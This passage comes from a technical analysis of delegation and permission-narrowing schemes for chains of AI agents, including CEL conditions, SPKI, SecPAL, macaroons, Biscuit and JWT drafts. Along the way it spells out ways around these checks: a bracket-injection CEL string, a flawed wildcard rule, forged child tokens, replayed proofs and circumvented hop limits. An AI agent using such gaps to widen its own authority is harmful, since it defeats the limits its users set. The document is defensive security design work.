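The text contains all of Planner's condition and then adds to it, so a careless check could take it for a restriction. But CEL groups the parts around `&&` first, which leaves `amount == 9000` as an alternative to everything before it. A payment of $9,000 passes. Brackets around the addition prevent this:

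`(amount <= 500) && (amount > 10 || amount == 9000)`

Now every payment must satisfy Planner's limit, and $9,000 fails. The March version therefore accepted only one form of narrower CEL condition. The child had to copy the parent's condition exactly, put it in brackets, and then add each further clause in its own brackets, joined by `&&`. The verifier was to check this by counting brackets, without working out what the condition meant. So if the parent's condition was `amount <= 500`, `amount <= 200` on its own failed the check, and Planner had to write `(amount <= 500) && (amount <= 200)` instead.

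Counting brackets has a trap of its own, because brackets inside quotation marks are ordinary text. If the parent's condition is `payee == "DataCo"`, an attacker could write

`(payee == "DataCo") && (payee != "(") || true || (payee == ")")`

A counter that ignores quotation marks includes the quoted opening bracket, which keeps the count above zero until the end, so it treats everything after `&&` as one clause in balanced brackets. But CEL parses `|| true` as outside any brackets, which makes the condition true for every payee. A safe counter has to recognise quoted text and therefore needs part of CEL's grammar.

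Negation reverses the comparison, because a rule that excludes less permits more. Suppose Planner may read any file except payroll.xlsx and bonuses.xlsx. If the child's rule excludes only payroll.xlsx, the child can also read bonuses.xlsx, so its permission is wider. Excluding a third file would make the permission narrower, but the March version rejected that too. It accepted only an identical negation, because approving a narrower rule would have required reversing the comparison for whatever the "not" contained, and Niyikiza considered the risk of errors and of diverging implementations too high. The excluded-set type can express the same rule and does accept a third exclusion, so whether an agent could tighten the rule depended on which of the two equivalent notations Ana's software had used.

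The rule for regular expressions, which describe text patterns, was equally strict. The child had to either repeat the parent's expression exactly or name one exact value that matched it. Niyikiza did not specify a dialect of regular expressions, so a comparison algorithm had no common language to work on.

### The faulty pattern rule

Patterns are file-name templates in which `*` stands for a run of characters. Under the March rule, a child pattern is narrower than a parent pattern ending in `*` if the child also ends in `*` and the text before its `*` begins with the text before the parent's `*`. In Niyikiza's example, the rule accepts `/data/reports/*` as narrower than `/data/*`.

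Section 3.4 of the same document, however, defines `*` as matching any characters except a path separator, the slash between folders. By that definition, `/data/*` matches /data/budget.csv but not /data/reports/budget.csv, which the child matches. A verifier following the rule would therefore accept the child as narrower, even though it allows only files the parent forbids.

Suppose Ana grants `/finance/q3/*` because she wants to keep the agents out of the subfolder `/finance/q3/board`. Planner could issue a token for `/finance/q3/board/*`, and it would pass the comparison. Nothing later would catch the error, because the algorithm tests an agent's call only against the last token in the chain. If it also tested the call against every earlier token, Ana's pattern would block access to the board papers. This requires a few more tests per call, but it would enforce the argument limits even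 if a comparison rule were wrong. Comparing the tokens would still be useful, since it exposes a bad delegation before anyone uses it and lets an auditor trust what Reader's token appears to allow.

Niyikiza probably meant `*` to include subfolders, since another example in the March text describes `/data/*` as covering the full /data subtree. Changing the definition to include them would make the rule correct. Alternatively, the definition could stay and the rule could accept a child only if the text it adds contains no slash, `?` or bracketed set of characters, because the draft allows the last two to match a slash.

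The June version instead removed patterns from the core vocabulary, along with regular expressions, CEL and negation, so the faulty rule disappeared without being corrected. The stated reason for the smaller vocabulary is that core types should have simple comparison rules that work the same everywhere. Path matching was left to registered extensions, and the draft gives an example of one that tests whether a file lies within a given folder. This example improves on the one in the March version, which required only that a path "must begin with" the folder's name and so would have accepted /finance/q3-payroll as part of /finance/q3.

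The cut means Ana cannot grant "everything in /finance/q3" with the nine core types alone. She can either list files by name, which doesn't cover files created later, or allow every path. The first row of her table therefore requires an extension, and any enforcement point that does not implement that extension must refuse the call.

Niyikiza says formal verification of the comparison rules is still in progress. Bounded model checking, which tries every case up to a fixed size, has found no counterexample with up to 8 constraints and 8 values. The March version reported the same result for the set-based types, while verification of the pattern rule was still under way. The result therefore did not cover the part of the language that contained the fault.

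### The cost of refusing what cannot be proved

A comparison procedure is sound if it never accepts a child permission that is wider than its parent, and conservative if it sometimes rejects one that is narrower. Niyikiza requires the procedure to be sound, to always finish, and to give the same answer in any two implementations, but allows it to be conservative. This is the right choice for security because a wrong refusal delays Ana's report, while a wrong acceptance could expose the payroll.

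The verifier can, however, refuse a permission that is actually narrower than its parent. If Planner may read any file except payroll.xlsx, it cannot give Reader a permission for exactly summary.pdf, because the list of accepted pairs has no entry for an exact value under an excluded set. If Planner may spend up to $200 per payment, it can authorize a payment of exactly $150 but not "either $100 or $150". An "any" constraint that allows amounts from 0 to 100 or from 100 to 500 does not accept a child allowing 50 to 300, because that range does not fit within either clause alone. A parent with a plain limit of $500 cannot have a child that combines a limit of $200 with some other condition, unless the parent's limit is already wrapped in an "all".

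An agent whose narrower rule fails the check can ask the original issuer for a new token, as the March version instructed for CEL conditions that do not fit the required form, but then it can no longer delegate without contacting a server. It can also pass on its own constraint unchanged, which always succeeds while hops remain. An agent under time pressure will tend to choose the second option. The check then still protects Ana's overall limit, but Reader ends up with more authority than Planner meant to give it. A vocabulary that is too strict can therefore work against least privilege, even if every comparison in it is sound.

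### Comparing meanings with a solver

Some policy languages allow software to compare what two rules mean. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true and can often prove that there are none. The analyser translates the child's and the parent's rules into formulas and uses the solver to look for a call that the child allows and the parent forbids. If no such call exists, the child is no wider. Otherwise, the solver can produce an example, which for the March patterns would be something like /data/reports/budget.csv. A solver would also accept a child rule of "exactly summary.pdf" under a parent rule of "anything except payroll.xlsx", which the syntactic rules reject.

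Cedar is the main candidate for this approach, and a program can test its policies for equivalence. A verifier can also use this test to check subsumption, because a child permission is no wider than its parent exactly when "child and parent" is equivalent to the child alone. If the child already lies within the parent, adding the parent's conditions changes nothing.

Niyikiza names Cedar as a possible basis for an extension, without recommending it, but the extension must also define how an enforcement point compares a child policy with its parent. Under the draft's conditions for extensions, this comparison may not depend on a problem that is computationally intractable in general. That is difficult to satisfy if policies can freely combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Comparing such conditions is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false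 values that satisfy a formula, which has no known algorithm that is fast in every case.

Solvers handle many practical formulas quickly, but a busy file store would still need a time limit on each check. A slow machine might then refuse a token that a fast one accepts, which would break the requirement that all implementations agree. Read strictly, the conditions would therefore rule out running a general solver inside the enforcement point, unless the extension limits what its policies can contain.

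The draft permits proof-carrying tokens, so Planner could run the solver instead of the file store and attach a proof that Researcher's policy is narrower. The file store would then check the proof, which is usually easier than finding one. The proof would have to be small, though, because the draft recommends a limit of 64 KB for a token and 256 KB for a whole chain.

### What a call does

All these methods compare rules about names and values, and none can establish what a tool does with them. Suppose Planner may use a tool called export and wants Researcher to have only a tool called share. In one company, share might create a link for viewing a report while export produces a full copy, which would make share narrower. In another, share might publish the report on the open web, which could make it wider. Niyikiza's check rejects share in both companies because it compares tool names as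 exact strings and share is not in Planner's list. This is safe, but it doesn't show which tool is more powerful. A solver can't determine that either unless someone supplies a formal description of both tools. Asor's ranks let a designer declare an order, such as share below export, but the comparison is correct only if the declared order is correct.

A tool can also change while its name stays the same. If an update to `share` adds a public link, every token that names `share` becomes more powerful, though its text is unchanged. The March version recommended including a version number or a content hash (a fingerprint of the tool's definition) in the tool's name so that it would mean the same thing to everyone in the chain. The June version's rules for tool names omit this advice. Asor's wildcards have a related problem, since a token for `crm.*` also covers operations the service adds later,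 such as `crm.export`.

The same gap exists between a value and what it refers to. Niyikiza leaves each tool responsible for finding the right resource from the arguments it receives. If /finance/q3/summary.pdf is a shortcut to the payroll file, Reader will receive the salaries even if every token in its chain passes every comparison.

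## What do the older logics of delegation offer?

The drafts by Niyikiza and Asor compare each credential with the one above it. Between the early 1990s and 2006, researchers designed several languages that instead treat authorization as a proof. With these languages, the file store combines its own rules with the signed statements sent with a request and allows the request if permission follows from them.

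### "Says" and "speaks for"

In 1993, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, built a logic around two relations. "A says s" means that principal A made the statement or request s. A principal can be a cryptographic key, which "says" whatever its owner signs with it. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that whatever A says counts as said by B too:

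(A ⇒ B) ⊃ ((A says s) ⊃ (B says s)),

where ⊃ means "implies". An entry on an access control list has the form "A controls s", which is short for (A says s) ⊃ s. In practice, the service obeys A on s.

The simplest way for Ana to delegate is to say that Planner speaks for her. Suppose the file store believes Ana about who speaks for her, and each agent passes on everything it has received.

1. Ana says (Planner ⇒ Ana). The file store believes her, so Planner ⇒ Ana.
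2. Planner says (Researcher ⇒ Ana). Planner speaks for Ana, so Ana says this too, and Researcher ⇒ Ana.
3. Researcher says (Reader ⇒ Ana). By the same reasoning, Reader ⇒ Ana.
4. Reader says "open payroll.xlsx". Ana therefore says it as well, and if she is on the list for that file, the file store opens it.

Every step is valid, and Reader ends up with all of Ana's rights. "Speaks for" covers everything a principal says, including statements about who else speaks for it, so Ana can't let Planner act for her without also letting it delegate.

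For ordinary delegation, Abadi and colleagues preferred a narrower relation, "B for A", a compound principal in which B acts on A's behalf with proof that A delegated to it. Reader's request comes from "Reader for Researcher for Planner for Ana", and the file store looks for a matching entry on its list. In their practical algorithm, the request and the entry must contain the same number of names, and each name in the request must speak for the name in the same position in the entry. If Agent is the group of registered agents, the entry "Agent for Agent for Agent for Ana" allows Reader's request but not one from a fourth agent added to the chain. The file store can also refuse Reader's request because it distrusts Researcher.

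However, the limits are in the file store's list, not in Ana's delegation. To narrow a grant, Ana adopts a role with fewer rights than she has, such as "Ana as Q3", and delegates only that role. Someone must already have written entries for it. If Planner decides during the job that Researcher should have $200, the payment service has no entry for a $200 role. Roles therefore suit limits that people know in advance, but the limits for agents are rarely known that early. The logic also leaves out expiry times.

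Access decisions were also hard to compute. Abadi and colleagues found that the full calculus is undecidable and that even a fairly general version of the access question takes exponential time. Their practical algorithm restricts the form of access control list entries and group memberships, and a prototype ran at adequate speed.

### Permissions inside the certificate

SPKI/SDSI, a certificate system from the late 1990s, moved the limits into the delegation itself. Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, set out its design. The document is RFC 2693, which the IETF published as Experimental, so it is not an internet standard. Each authorization certificate has five parts: an issuer, a subject, a flag for whether the subject may delegate, a permission and a period of validity. A verifier combines two neighbouring certificates with this rule:

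⟨I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁⟩ + ⟨I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂⟩ → ⟨I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂⟩

The rule applies only if the first subject is the second issuer (S₁ = I₂), the first certificate allows delegation (D₁ is true), and both intersections succeed. For access to files, Ana's chain reduces as follows.

| Issuer | Subject | May delegate | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Planner | yes | paths beginning /finance/q3/ | 14:00 |
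| Planner | Researcher | yes | paths beginning /finance/q3/ | not stated |
| Researcher | Reader | no | /finance/q3/summary.pdf | 13:00 |
| **Result:** Ana | Reader | no | /finance/q3/summary.pdf | 13:00 |

Planner's certificate has no expiry time, but the intersection applies Ana's 14:00 limit to it. This is the meet from Asor's draft, except that the verifier calculates it rather than checking the delegator's result. An over-wide certificate therefore does no harm, although anyone who reads it without the rest of the chain will overestimate what it allows.

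SPKI permissions can describe a tool's arguments fairly well. They are lists of values, compared position by position, and can include sets, prefixes and ranges. But a list that stops early allows anything in the remaining positions, so it can leave an argument such as copy_to unrestricted.

### A flag or a hop count?

Ellison and colleagues record three positions among SPKI's designers on how to control onward delegation. Some wanted no control, because a keyholder forbidden to delegate can still lend out its private key or sign requests for somebody else. Others wanted a yes/no flag. Their example was the US Commerce Department, which might authorize a manufacturer to declare software exportable but would want a direct legal agreement with every manufacturer that had this power. The rest wanted a hop count, which was the original design.

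The group chose the flag over the count because nobody could predict the right depth. Even creating a temporary key for a laptop uses up a hop. A count also doesn't limit the number of delegates at each level. Depth is even harder to predict with agents, because Ana doesn't know how Planner will divide the work. But she can still set a generous count to stop runaway chains without predicting the exact depth. With only a flag, a chain can continue until some agent chooses to end it.

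The *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, revives the case for no control over re-delegation and applies it to AI agents. It calls limits on re-delegation an anti-pattern. In its example, Bob may query and update a resource but may not delegate. He wants to run a program that only needs to query. Since he can't delegate just that permission, the program has to use his secret, which gives it more access than it needs, and the log attributes its requests to Bob.

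This is a good argument against forbidding delegation where an agent needs help. It is weaker if the agent's key is in hardware or separate software that the model cannot read, because the agent has no secret to share. The agent can still relay another agent's requests, but the record will at least show which agent broke the rule.

The flag also has a loophole. A certificate can name its subject indirectly, such as "the key that Reader calls current". Reader defines that name and can attach it to another agent's key, so it can delegate even if its flag is "no". Ellison and colleagues present this as useful for replacing old keys. For agents, Ana's software should put the key itself in the certificate.

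SPKI supports revocation through online checks. A certificate can require the verifier to consult a current revocation list, but the issuer is not allowed to replace a list before it expires. If the list is valid until 12:30 and Ana stops the job at noon, the agents may keep their access for another half hour. A fresh check for every request removes the delay, but the file store must contact a server each time.

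### From keys to attributes

SPKI belongs to a family of trust-management systems that began with PolicyMaker in 1996. An ordinary certificate ties a key to a name, whereas a trust-management credential can tie a key directly to permission for a specific task (Blaze, 1999, *The KeyNote Trust-Management System*). PolicyMaker's credentials could contain full programs, which made them flexible but left no general way to compare two of them. KeyNote's credentials simply delegate permissions from one key to another.

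*Delegation Logic* (Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, 2003) illustrates a limit of KeyNote with a bookshop that wants to give students a 15% discount. KeyNote cannot express "anyone who is a student gets the discount". One workaround is for the university to sign a discount credential for every student, and to do the same for every other business with a student offer. Ana faces the same problem if she wants to let Planner use any agent her IT department has certified, including agents she has never heard of.

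Delegation Logic solves this with statements about attributes. The shop can trust any accredited university to say who is a student, and trust an accrediting board to say which institutions are universities. The language translates these statements into if-then rules based on Datalog, a restricted rule language that the token format Biscuit also uses. Datalog has no functions for building new values, so a program can derive only finitely many conclusions from a finite set of facts.

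Delegation Logic can also limit delegation depth and require several approvals. PolicyMaker, KeyNote and SPKI already allowed rules such as "two of these three named managers". Li and colleagues added thresholds over groups whose members are identified by credentials, such as "any two cashiers". With a threshold of this kind, Ana's company could appoint a fourth finance manager without rewriting its payment rule.

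RT, a later family of languages, organises attributes into roles that each principal defines for itself. The rule

Finance.reader ← Finance.partner.agent

gives the reader role to every agent that any of the finance department's partners has vouched for. RT is based on Datalog, and in such a language new statements can add members to a role but never remove any.

This makes a worst-case test possible. For a fixed set of principals, an analyst can keep the trusted principals' rules, assume that the others issue every statement they can, and evaluate the rules once. If Reader has no access to payroll even then, no later statement by the untrusted principals can give it access. In the general model of Harrison and colleagues, the corresponding question is undecidable. The RT test has a limitation, however. RT cannot restrict re-delegation, so the test may show that far more agents could gain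 access than Ana intended.

### Ana's grant in SecPAL

*SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) presents a language from Microsoft Research that keeps delegation explicit and reads almost like English. Its main construct is "can say". If a file store's policy states that Ana can say who may read a file, the store accepts her statements on that subject only. A subscript of 0 on "can say" prevents the delegate from passing the decision on, and ∞ allows the delegate to pass it on without limit. A policy author can allow a fixed number of hops by nesting one "can say" inside another.

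In slightly simplified notation, these four rules cover Reader's access:

```
1. FileStore says Ana can say∞ x can read f
     if f within /finance
2. Ana says Planner can say0 x can say0 y can read f
     if f within /finance/q3, time <= 14:00
3. Planner says Researcher can say0 y can read f
     if f within /finance/q3
4. Researcher says Reader can read /finance/q3/summary.pdf
     if time <= 13:00
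```

At 12:30, Reader asks for summary.pdf, and the file store tries to derive "FileStore says Reader can read summary.pdf".

- Rule 2, with Researcher for x, Reader for y and summary.pdf for f, gives: Ana says Planner can say0 Researcher can say0 Reader can read summary.pdf.
- By rule 3, Planner does say that Researcher can say0 Reader can read summary.pdf. Ana accepts Planner's word on this, so she now says it too.
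- By rule 4, Researcher says Reader can read summary.pdf. Ana accepts this as well.
- By rule 1, the file store accepts Ana's word, and Reader gets the file.

The same request fails at 13:15 because rule 4 no longer holds. If Researcher adds a rule giving Reader the payroll file, a request for that file still fails, because rules 2 and 3 cover only /finance/q3. The file store tests each request against every link, so it never has to determine whether one rule is narrower than another. Niyikiza's March draft lacked this safeguard.

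If Reader tries to bring in a fourth agent, no rule makes Ana accept Reader's word. The right to delegate access is also separate from the right to use it. None of these rules lets Planner itself read anything, so Ana would need to add another rule to allow that.

Hop limits are easy to get wrong, and Becker and colleagues describe a way around them in Delegation Logic and in XrML, a language for digital media licences. Suppose Ana lets Planner decide who may read a file but forbids it to pass that decision on. Planner writes that anyone "cleared" may read the file, and then lets Researcher say who is cleared. Researcher now decides who reads the file, although Planner never formally delegated that decision. In SecPAL, the 0 that forbids Planner to delegate also applies to every condition its statement depends on, so the file store rejects a conclusion that rests on Researcher's word. Becker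 and colleagues were promoting SecPAL as a rival language, but they give the counterexample in full and prove that SecPAL blocks it. The proof covers only formal statements, so Planner can still ask Researcher in an ordinary message whom to clear and sign the answer it gets.

SecPAL can also require every delegator in a chain to meet a condition. In one of the paper's examples, each delegator must have an email address at a particular company. Ana's company could similarly require every delegating agent to be on its register.

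SecPAL decides a request by translating the rules into Datalog with added constraints. Evaluation always finishes, and its running time grows polynomially with the number of plain facts, because SecPAL ensures that every variable in a constraint has a known value before the constraint is tested. Checking "f within /finance/q3" then means comparing two known paths, so designers can add new kinds of constraint without making evaluation intractable.

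### How the languages score

| Requirement | Abadi and colleagues | SPKI/SDSI | SecPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditions on the whole chain | Yes | Partly: every link must be valid, but the result names only the two ends | Yes |
| 2. Attenuation | Partly: through roles defined in advance | Yes, by intersection | Yes, by testing each link |
| 3. Separate right to delegate | Partly: the service decides which delegations to believe | Yes | Yes |
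| 4. Depth limits | Partly: through the length of list entries | No, only yes or no | Yes |
| 5. Time and context | No | Partly: dates and online checks | Yes |
| 6. Several approvals | Yes, as joint principals | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Conditions on history | No | No | Partly: if the service records events as facts |
| 8. Answers beyond yes and no | No | No | No |
| 9. Revocation | No | Yes, with online checks | Partly: the withdrawal must reach the verifier |
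| 10. Audit record | Partly: the compound name shows the chain | Partly: the certificates show the chain | Yes, as a proof of each decision |
| 11. Same meaning across organisations | No | No | No |

SecPAL scores best and covers most of what Ana needs for files. Limiting payments is harder, because SecPAL keeps no running total that could hold Researcher to $200. Becker and colleagues handle history outside the rules. In their banking example, the service records who initiated a payment, and a later query checks that somebody else authorizes it. Ana's payment service could keep a total similarly. But if several services share the budget, they all need the same up-to-date record, which SecPAL doesn't provide.

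Handling tool arguments also requires work outside the policy language. SecPAL turns each incoming request into a query using a table that a programmer has to write. If the entry for the reading tool omits the copy_to argument, no rule will restrict that argument. Two companies can run identical SecPAL rules and mean different things by "read", because each service defines its own verbs.

### Why few people used them

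Becker and colleagues wrote in 2006 that authorization languages of this kind were "not used much", and named poor usability as a major obstacle. Some languages used verbose XML, a text format designed mainly for machines, while others required knowledge of formal logic that system administrators rarely had. This is the most direct explanation on record, but Becker and colleagues were introducing a more readable alternative, SecPAL, and offered no user study to support their explanation. Readability is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since SecPAL's rules are close to plain English and the protocols that agents use in 2026 have not adopted them.

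There is better evidence that some of the languages had technical defects. Becker and colleagues cite analyses showing that SPKI's decision procedure misses some valid conclusions, and that XrML's gives unintended results and can take impractically long. Any effect of these defects on adoption is conjecture. Ellison and colleagues expected slow adoption from the start, so they designed SPKI's reduction procedure to accept other certificate formats.

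According to Bucci and colleagues, the designers of the first multi-user computers built access control to isolate users from one another, and later systems added sharing to that foundation. This historical explanation fits the long dominance of access control lists, but Bucci and colleagues do not test it against others.

Low demand is another possible reason, though this is also conjecture. Within one company, an administrator can simply add a name to a list, and long chains of delegation between strangers may have been too rare to justify learning a new language. If so, AI agents could create that demand. But more delegation would not solve the problem if the main obstacle was usability, because someone would still have to write rule 2 correctly.

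## Can the rules be carried inside the credential?

In SecPAL, the file store needs the rules that Ana, Planner and Researcher wrote before it can decide on Reader's request. Several token formats instead let Reader carry these rules inside its credential. They also let an agent narrow the credential before passing it on, without contacting the service that issued it. Niyikiza contrasts this with OAuth's token exchange, which requires a call to the authorization server (the service that issues access tokens) at every hop. If that server is unreachable, Planner can't delegate properly and may forward its own token.

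### Macaroons

The simplest of these credentials is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014). It consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a tag that protects the list. The tag comes from a keyed hash, a function H(key, text) that turns a secret key and a text into a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string, but recovering the key from the string is infeasible.

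Suppose the file store issues Planner's macaroon and has a secret key K. It computes three tags, using each one as the key for the next:

t₀ = H(K, "job 17")

t₁ = H(t₀, "file within /finance/q3")

t₂ = H(t₁, "time ≤ 14:00")

Planner receives the identifier, the two caveats and t₂, but not K, t₀ or t₁. It passes the macaroon to Researcher unchanged. To narrow it for Reader, Researcher continues the sequence from t₂:

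t₃ = H(t₂, "file = /finance/q3/summary.pdf")

t₄ = H(t₃, "time ≤ 13:00")

Reader receives all four caveats and t₄. When Reader asks for the file, the file store recomputes the five tags from K and compares the last one with t₄. It then tests the request against every caveat.

Reader can't remove the last caveat, because the shorter list needs the tag t₃ and Reader can't derive t₃ from t₄. If Reader edits an earlier caveat, every later tag changes, and Reader can't compute the new ones. It can only add caveats, and since every caveat must hold, an addition never widens access. The file store therefore doesn't need a subsumption check. If Researcher added "file = payroll.xlsx", the macaroon would become useless, because no file satisfies both that caveat and Ana's.

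The drawback is the shared key. A service needs K to recompute t₀, but a service with K can also issue macaroons without any caveats. This may be acceptable inside one company. But if an outside data vendor must check Ana's macaroon, the company must either trust the vendor with K or answer a query from the vendor for every request. Asor rejects macaroons for agent chains for this reason.

Macaroons also don't record who delegated to whom. Planner can copy its macaroon to any number of agents without adding a caveat, so the file store can't count hops to enforce Ana's limit of two more. And a basic macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it.

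### Biscuit

Biscuit, a later token format, replaces the keyed hash with public-key signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with the matching public key. The issuer signs a first block of rules, which includes a fresh public key, and gives Planner the matching private key along with the token. To narrow the token, an agent adds a block containing further rules and a new public key, and signs it with the private key it received. It passes on only the new private key with the token. Reader can't strip out Researcher's block, because the shorter token would need a private key that Researcher didn't pass on. The data vendor can check the token with the issuer's public key but can't issue one.

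The rules are in a variant of Datalog. In slightly simplified notation, Researcher's block for Reader could contain two checks:

```
check if resource("/finance/q3/summary.pdf")
check if time($t), $t <= 13:00
```

The file store supplies facts about the request, such as the file's name and the current time, and every check in every block must succeed. A block can also contain its own facts, so Reader could add one that gives it the right to read payroll. But an added block can only restrict access, because by default Biscuit ignores facts from later blocks when it evaluates the issuer's checks and the file store's policy. Reader's invented right could therefore satisfy only Reader's own checks.

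Niyikiza and Asor both object that Biscuit requires a Datalog engine at every enforcement point, and Asor adds that its binary format is not an IETF format. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because their own drafts also require new code at every enforcement point, including comparison rules that Biscuit doesn't need. Niyikiza's better argument is that Biscuit has no built-in hop limit and is commonly used as a bearer token. In the March draft, Niyikiza also credited Biscuit with closing the gap in proof of possession that macaroons left, but dropped that claim in the June version.

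### Ana's chain as three signed tokens

Both drafts build on JSON Web Tokens, a signed text format that OAuth software already handles. In Niyikiza's design, each token contains its holder's public key, and the holder signs the next token with the matching private key. Planner first sends the company's authorization server its public key and a list of the tools and limits it wants. The server signs the first token, called the root token, and takes no further part in the chain.

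| Field | Planner's token | Researcher's token | Reader's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | authorization server | Planner | Researcher |
| Holder's key (`cnf`) | Planner's | Researcher's | Reader's |
| Parent hash (`par_hash`) | none | hash of Planner's token | hash of Researcher's token |
| Depth (`del_depth`) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum depth (`del_max_depth`) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 14:00 | 14:00 | 13:00 |
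| File tool | anything in /finance/q3 | anything in /finance/q3 | only summary.pdf |
| Payment tool | up to $500 per payment | up to $200 per payment | not listed |

At 12:30, Reader asks to open summary.pdf. It sends all three tokens and a proof of possession, a short message that it signs with its private key. The proof contains the last token's identifier, the tool, the exact arguments and the time. The file store then checks the chain token by token.

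1. It checks that the chain is within the size limits and that no token identifier appears twice.
2. It verifies the root token with the authorization server's public key, and confirms that this token has depth 0, no parent hash and a valid expiry time.
3. It verifies each later token with the key in the token above. The depth must rise by exactly one and stay within the maximum, the expiry must be no later than the parent's, the permissions must be no wider, and the parent hash must match.
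4. It confirms that the number of tokens is one more than Reader's depth.
5. It tests the requested tool and arguments against Reader's token.
6. It verifies the proof with Reader's key, compares its contents with the request, and checks that its time is within about 30 seconds of the file store's clock.

At 13:05, the same request fails in step 3 because Reader's token has expired. If Researcher writes a payment limit of $300 into a child token, the comparison in step 3 rejects it. If Reader signs a token for a fourth agent, that token has depth 3 and the chain fails. Someone who copies all three tokens fails at step 6 because they can't produce Reader's signature.

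The parent hash ties each token to a single parent. The signatures link a token only to the key above it, and one key can hold several tokens. Suppose Planner is also doing a budget review for Ben, whose token allows the same files. Without the hash, a child that Planner derived from Ana's token could also be passed off as a child of Ben's, because its signature would be valid and its permissions narrower. The log would then show Reader's access as part of Ben's job, and stopping Ana's job might not stop Reader.

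The chain proves which keys took part, but not that Ana started the job. Niyikiza omits the field that names the user, because nothing in the design would stop an agent from putting any name in it. The draft's example request uses the OAuth procedure for software that requests a token on its own behalf. The company has to record separately that Planner's root token came from Ana's instruction, or she will find only keys in the log. Asor's tokens do include a subject field, but the draft's verification steps don't compare it from one token to the next.

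### Proving who sent the request

The drafts also differ in what the holder signs. Asor's draft uses DPoP, an OAuth standard for proof of possession. As Niyikiza points out, a DPoP proof covers the web address and the type of request, but not a tool's arguments. Suppose Researcher pays a data vendor $180 through a gateway that decrypts its traffic. A compromised gateway could change the amount to $200, and the DPoP proof would still match. The proof in Niyikiza's draft contains the amount, so the payment service would detect the change.

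Neither the chain nor the signature stops somebody from capturing a request and sending it again. Niyikiza estimates that a captured proof stays usable for roughly 60 seconds with the recommended clock tolerance. A repeated file read does little harm, but a repeated payment costs another $180. For actions with side effects, the draft therefore requires enforcement points to store the identifier of every proof they have accepted. If several servers take payments, they must share these records or require each proof to name the server it is for. The payment service can therefore verify the chain offline but must keep records to make payments safely.

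Asor's algorithm has a more basic gap. Its first step checks every signature in the chain but specifies which key to use only for the root token. An implementation that accepts a valid signature from any key would be open to forgery. An attacker who obtained a copy of Planner's token could write a child token for its own key, compute the correct parent hash from the copy, and sign the child itself. The child would pass all the remaining steps. Asor presumably intends the parent's holder to sign, as Niyikiza requires, but the draft needs to specify this, as well as where the verifier finds the full key, because Asor's tokens contain only a hash of it.

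### One field with two meanings

Both drafts have a field called `del_max_depth`, but it sets a different limit in each. Niyikiza's draft accepts a token whose depth is less than or equal to the maximum. Asor's draft defines the field as the maximum length of the chain and requires the last token's depth to be below it. Since the root has depth 0, the field limits the number of delegations after the root token in Niyikiza's draft and the total number of tokens in Asor's.

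| `del_max_depth` | Deepest token Niyikiza accepts | Deepest token Asor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | depth 1 | depth 0 |
| 2 | depth 2 | depth 1 |
| 3 | depth 3 | depth 2 |

Ana allows two further hops, so her software would naturally set the limit to 2. Reader's token, at depth 2, is valid under Niyikiza's rule, but under Asor's rule it fails the test 2 < 2 and the file store rejects the whole chain. It is more dangerous if the software sets the limit to 3 to satisfy Asor's rule and an enforcement point applies Niyikiza's, because Reader can then bring in a fourth agent.

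The disagreement persists in the latest versions. Niyikiza's March and June drafts have the same rule, and Asor's September draft cites the June one. A complete implementation could tell the two kinds of token apart because their permissions carry different type labels. But Niyikiza and Asor both propose registering `del_max_depth` in the same public list of token fields, and general-purpose software would interpret the field in only one way. Asor hopes to converge with Niyikiza's draft, so a later version may resolve the disagreement. Niyikiza's count is the better choice because it directly gives the number of further hops a person intends to allow, and 0 clearly means none.

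Asor's check also fails to enforce a limit that an agent lowers partway down the chain. Say the root token has a maximum of 3, and Planner gives Researcher a token with a maximum of 2 so that Researcher can't delegate. Researcher signs a token for Reader anyway and copies the 2 into it. Asor's algorithm compares the length of the chain only with the root's 3, and checks that no child raises its parent's maximum. Both tests pass, so Planner's stricter limit has no effect. Niyikiza compares each token's depth with its parent's maximum, which catches the extra hop.

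### Tokens for delegating and tokens for acting

Niyikiza's March version had two types of token. A delegation token let its holder derive further tokens but not call any tool. An execution token let its holder call tools. Planner could have received a delegation token for the payment tool and used it to give Researcher spending rights, but it couldn't have spent money with that token itself. A child token of a different type from its parent also had to have a different holder key. According to the draft, this meant an agent couldn't use the same key both to delegate and to act.

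The rules didn't fully support that claim. The holder of an execution token could also derive further execution tokens, and it signed them with the same key it used for calling tools. A delegation token couldn't reliably keep its holder from acting either, because Planner could create a second key and issue itself an execution token, though this would use up one hop and leave a trace in the chain. Although the split was a poor way to forbid an agent to spend, it helped protect keys, because an attacker who stole only the planning key couldn't immediately call a tool with it.

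The June version drops the two types. Any holder may act, and any holder below the maximum depth may delegate. It now recommends separate keys for planning and acting but doesn't require them. As with *DelegateGuard*, letting Planner spend money without letting it pass that right on takes two grants. Here they are a root token for the files with a maximum depth of 2 and another for payments with a maximum depth of 0.

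### Choosing how far to narrow

A token format can enforce the limits Planner gives Researcher, but Planner still has to choose them. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems from 2026 that combine credentials with narrower grants for particular work. CAPMAS, a design for multi-agent systems, selects permissions based on what the task means and issues them as macaroons. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) covers delegation across MCP and A2A and uses signed credentials to bind authority to specific invocations.

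The two parts of CAPMAS offer different levels of assurance. Zhou and Zhang note that the choice of permissions may depend on a model, whereas the cryptography prevents later agents from expanding them. If the model grants access to a whole folder when the task is to summarise one document, the macaroon protects that excessive grant just as it would a correct one. Binding authority to a specific invocation, as AIP does, leaves less room for excessive permissions, but Planner often can't predict which call Researcher will make.

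### The parent token stays valid

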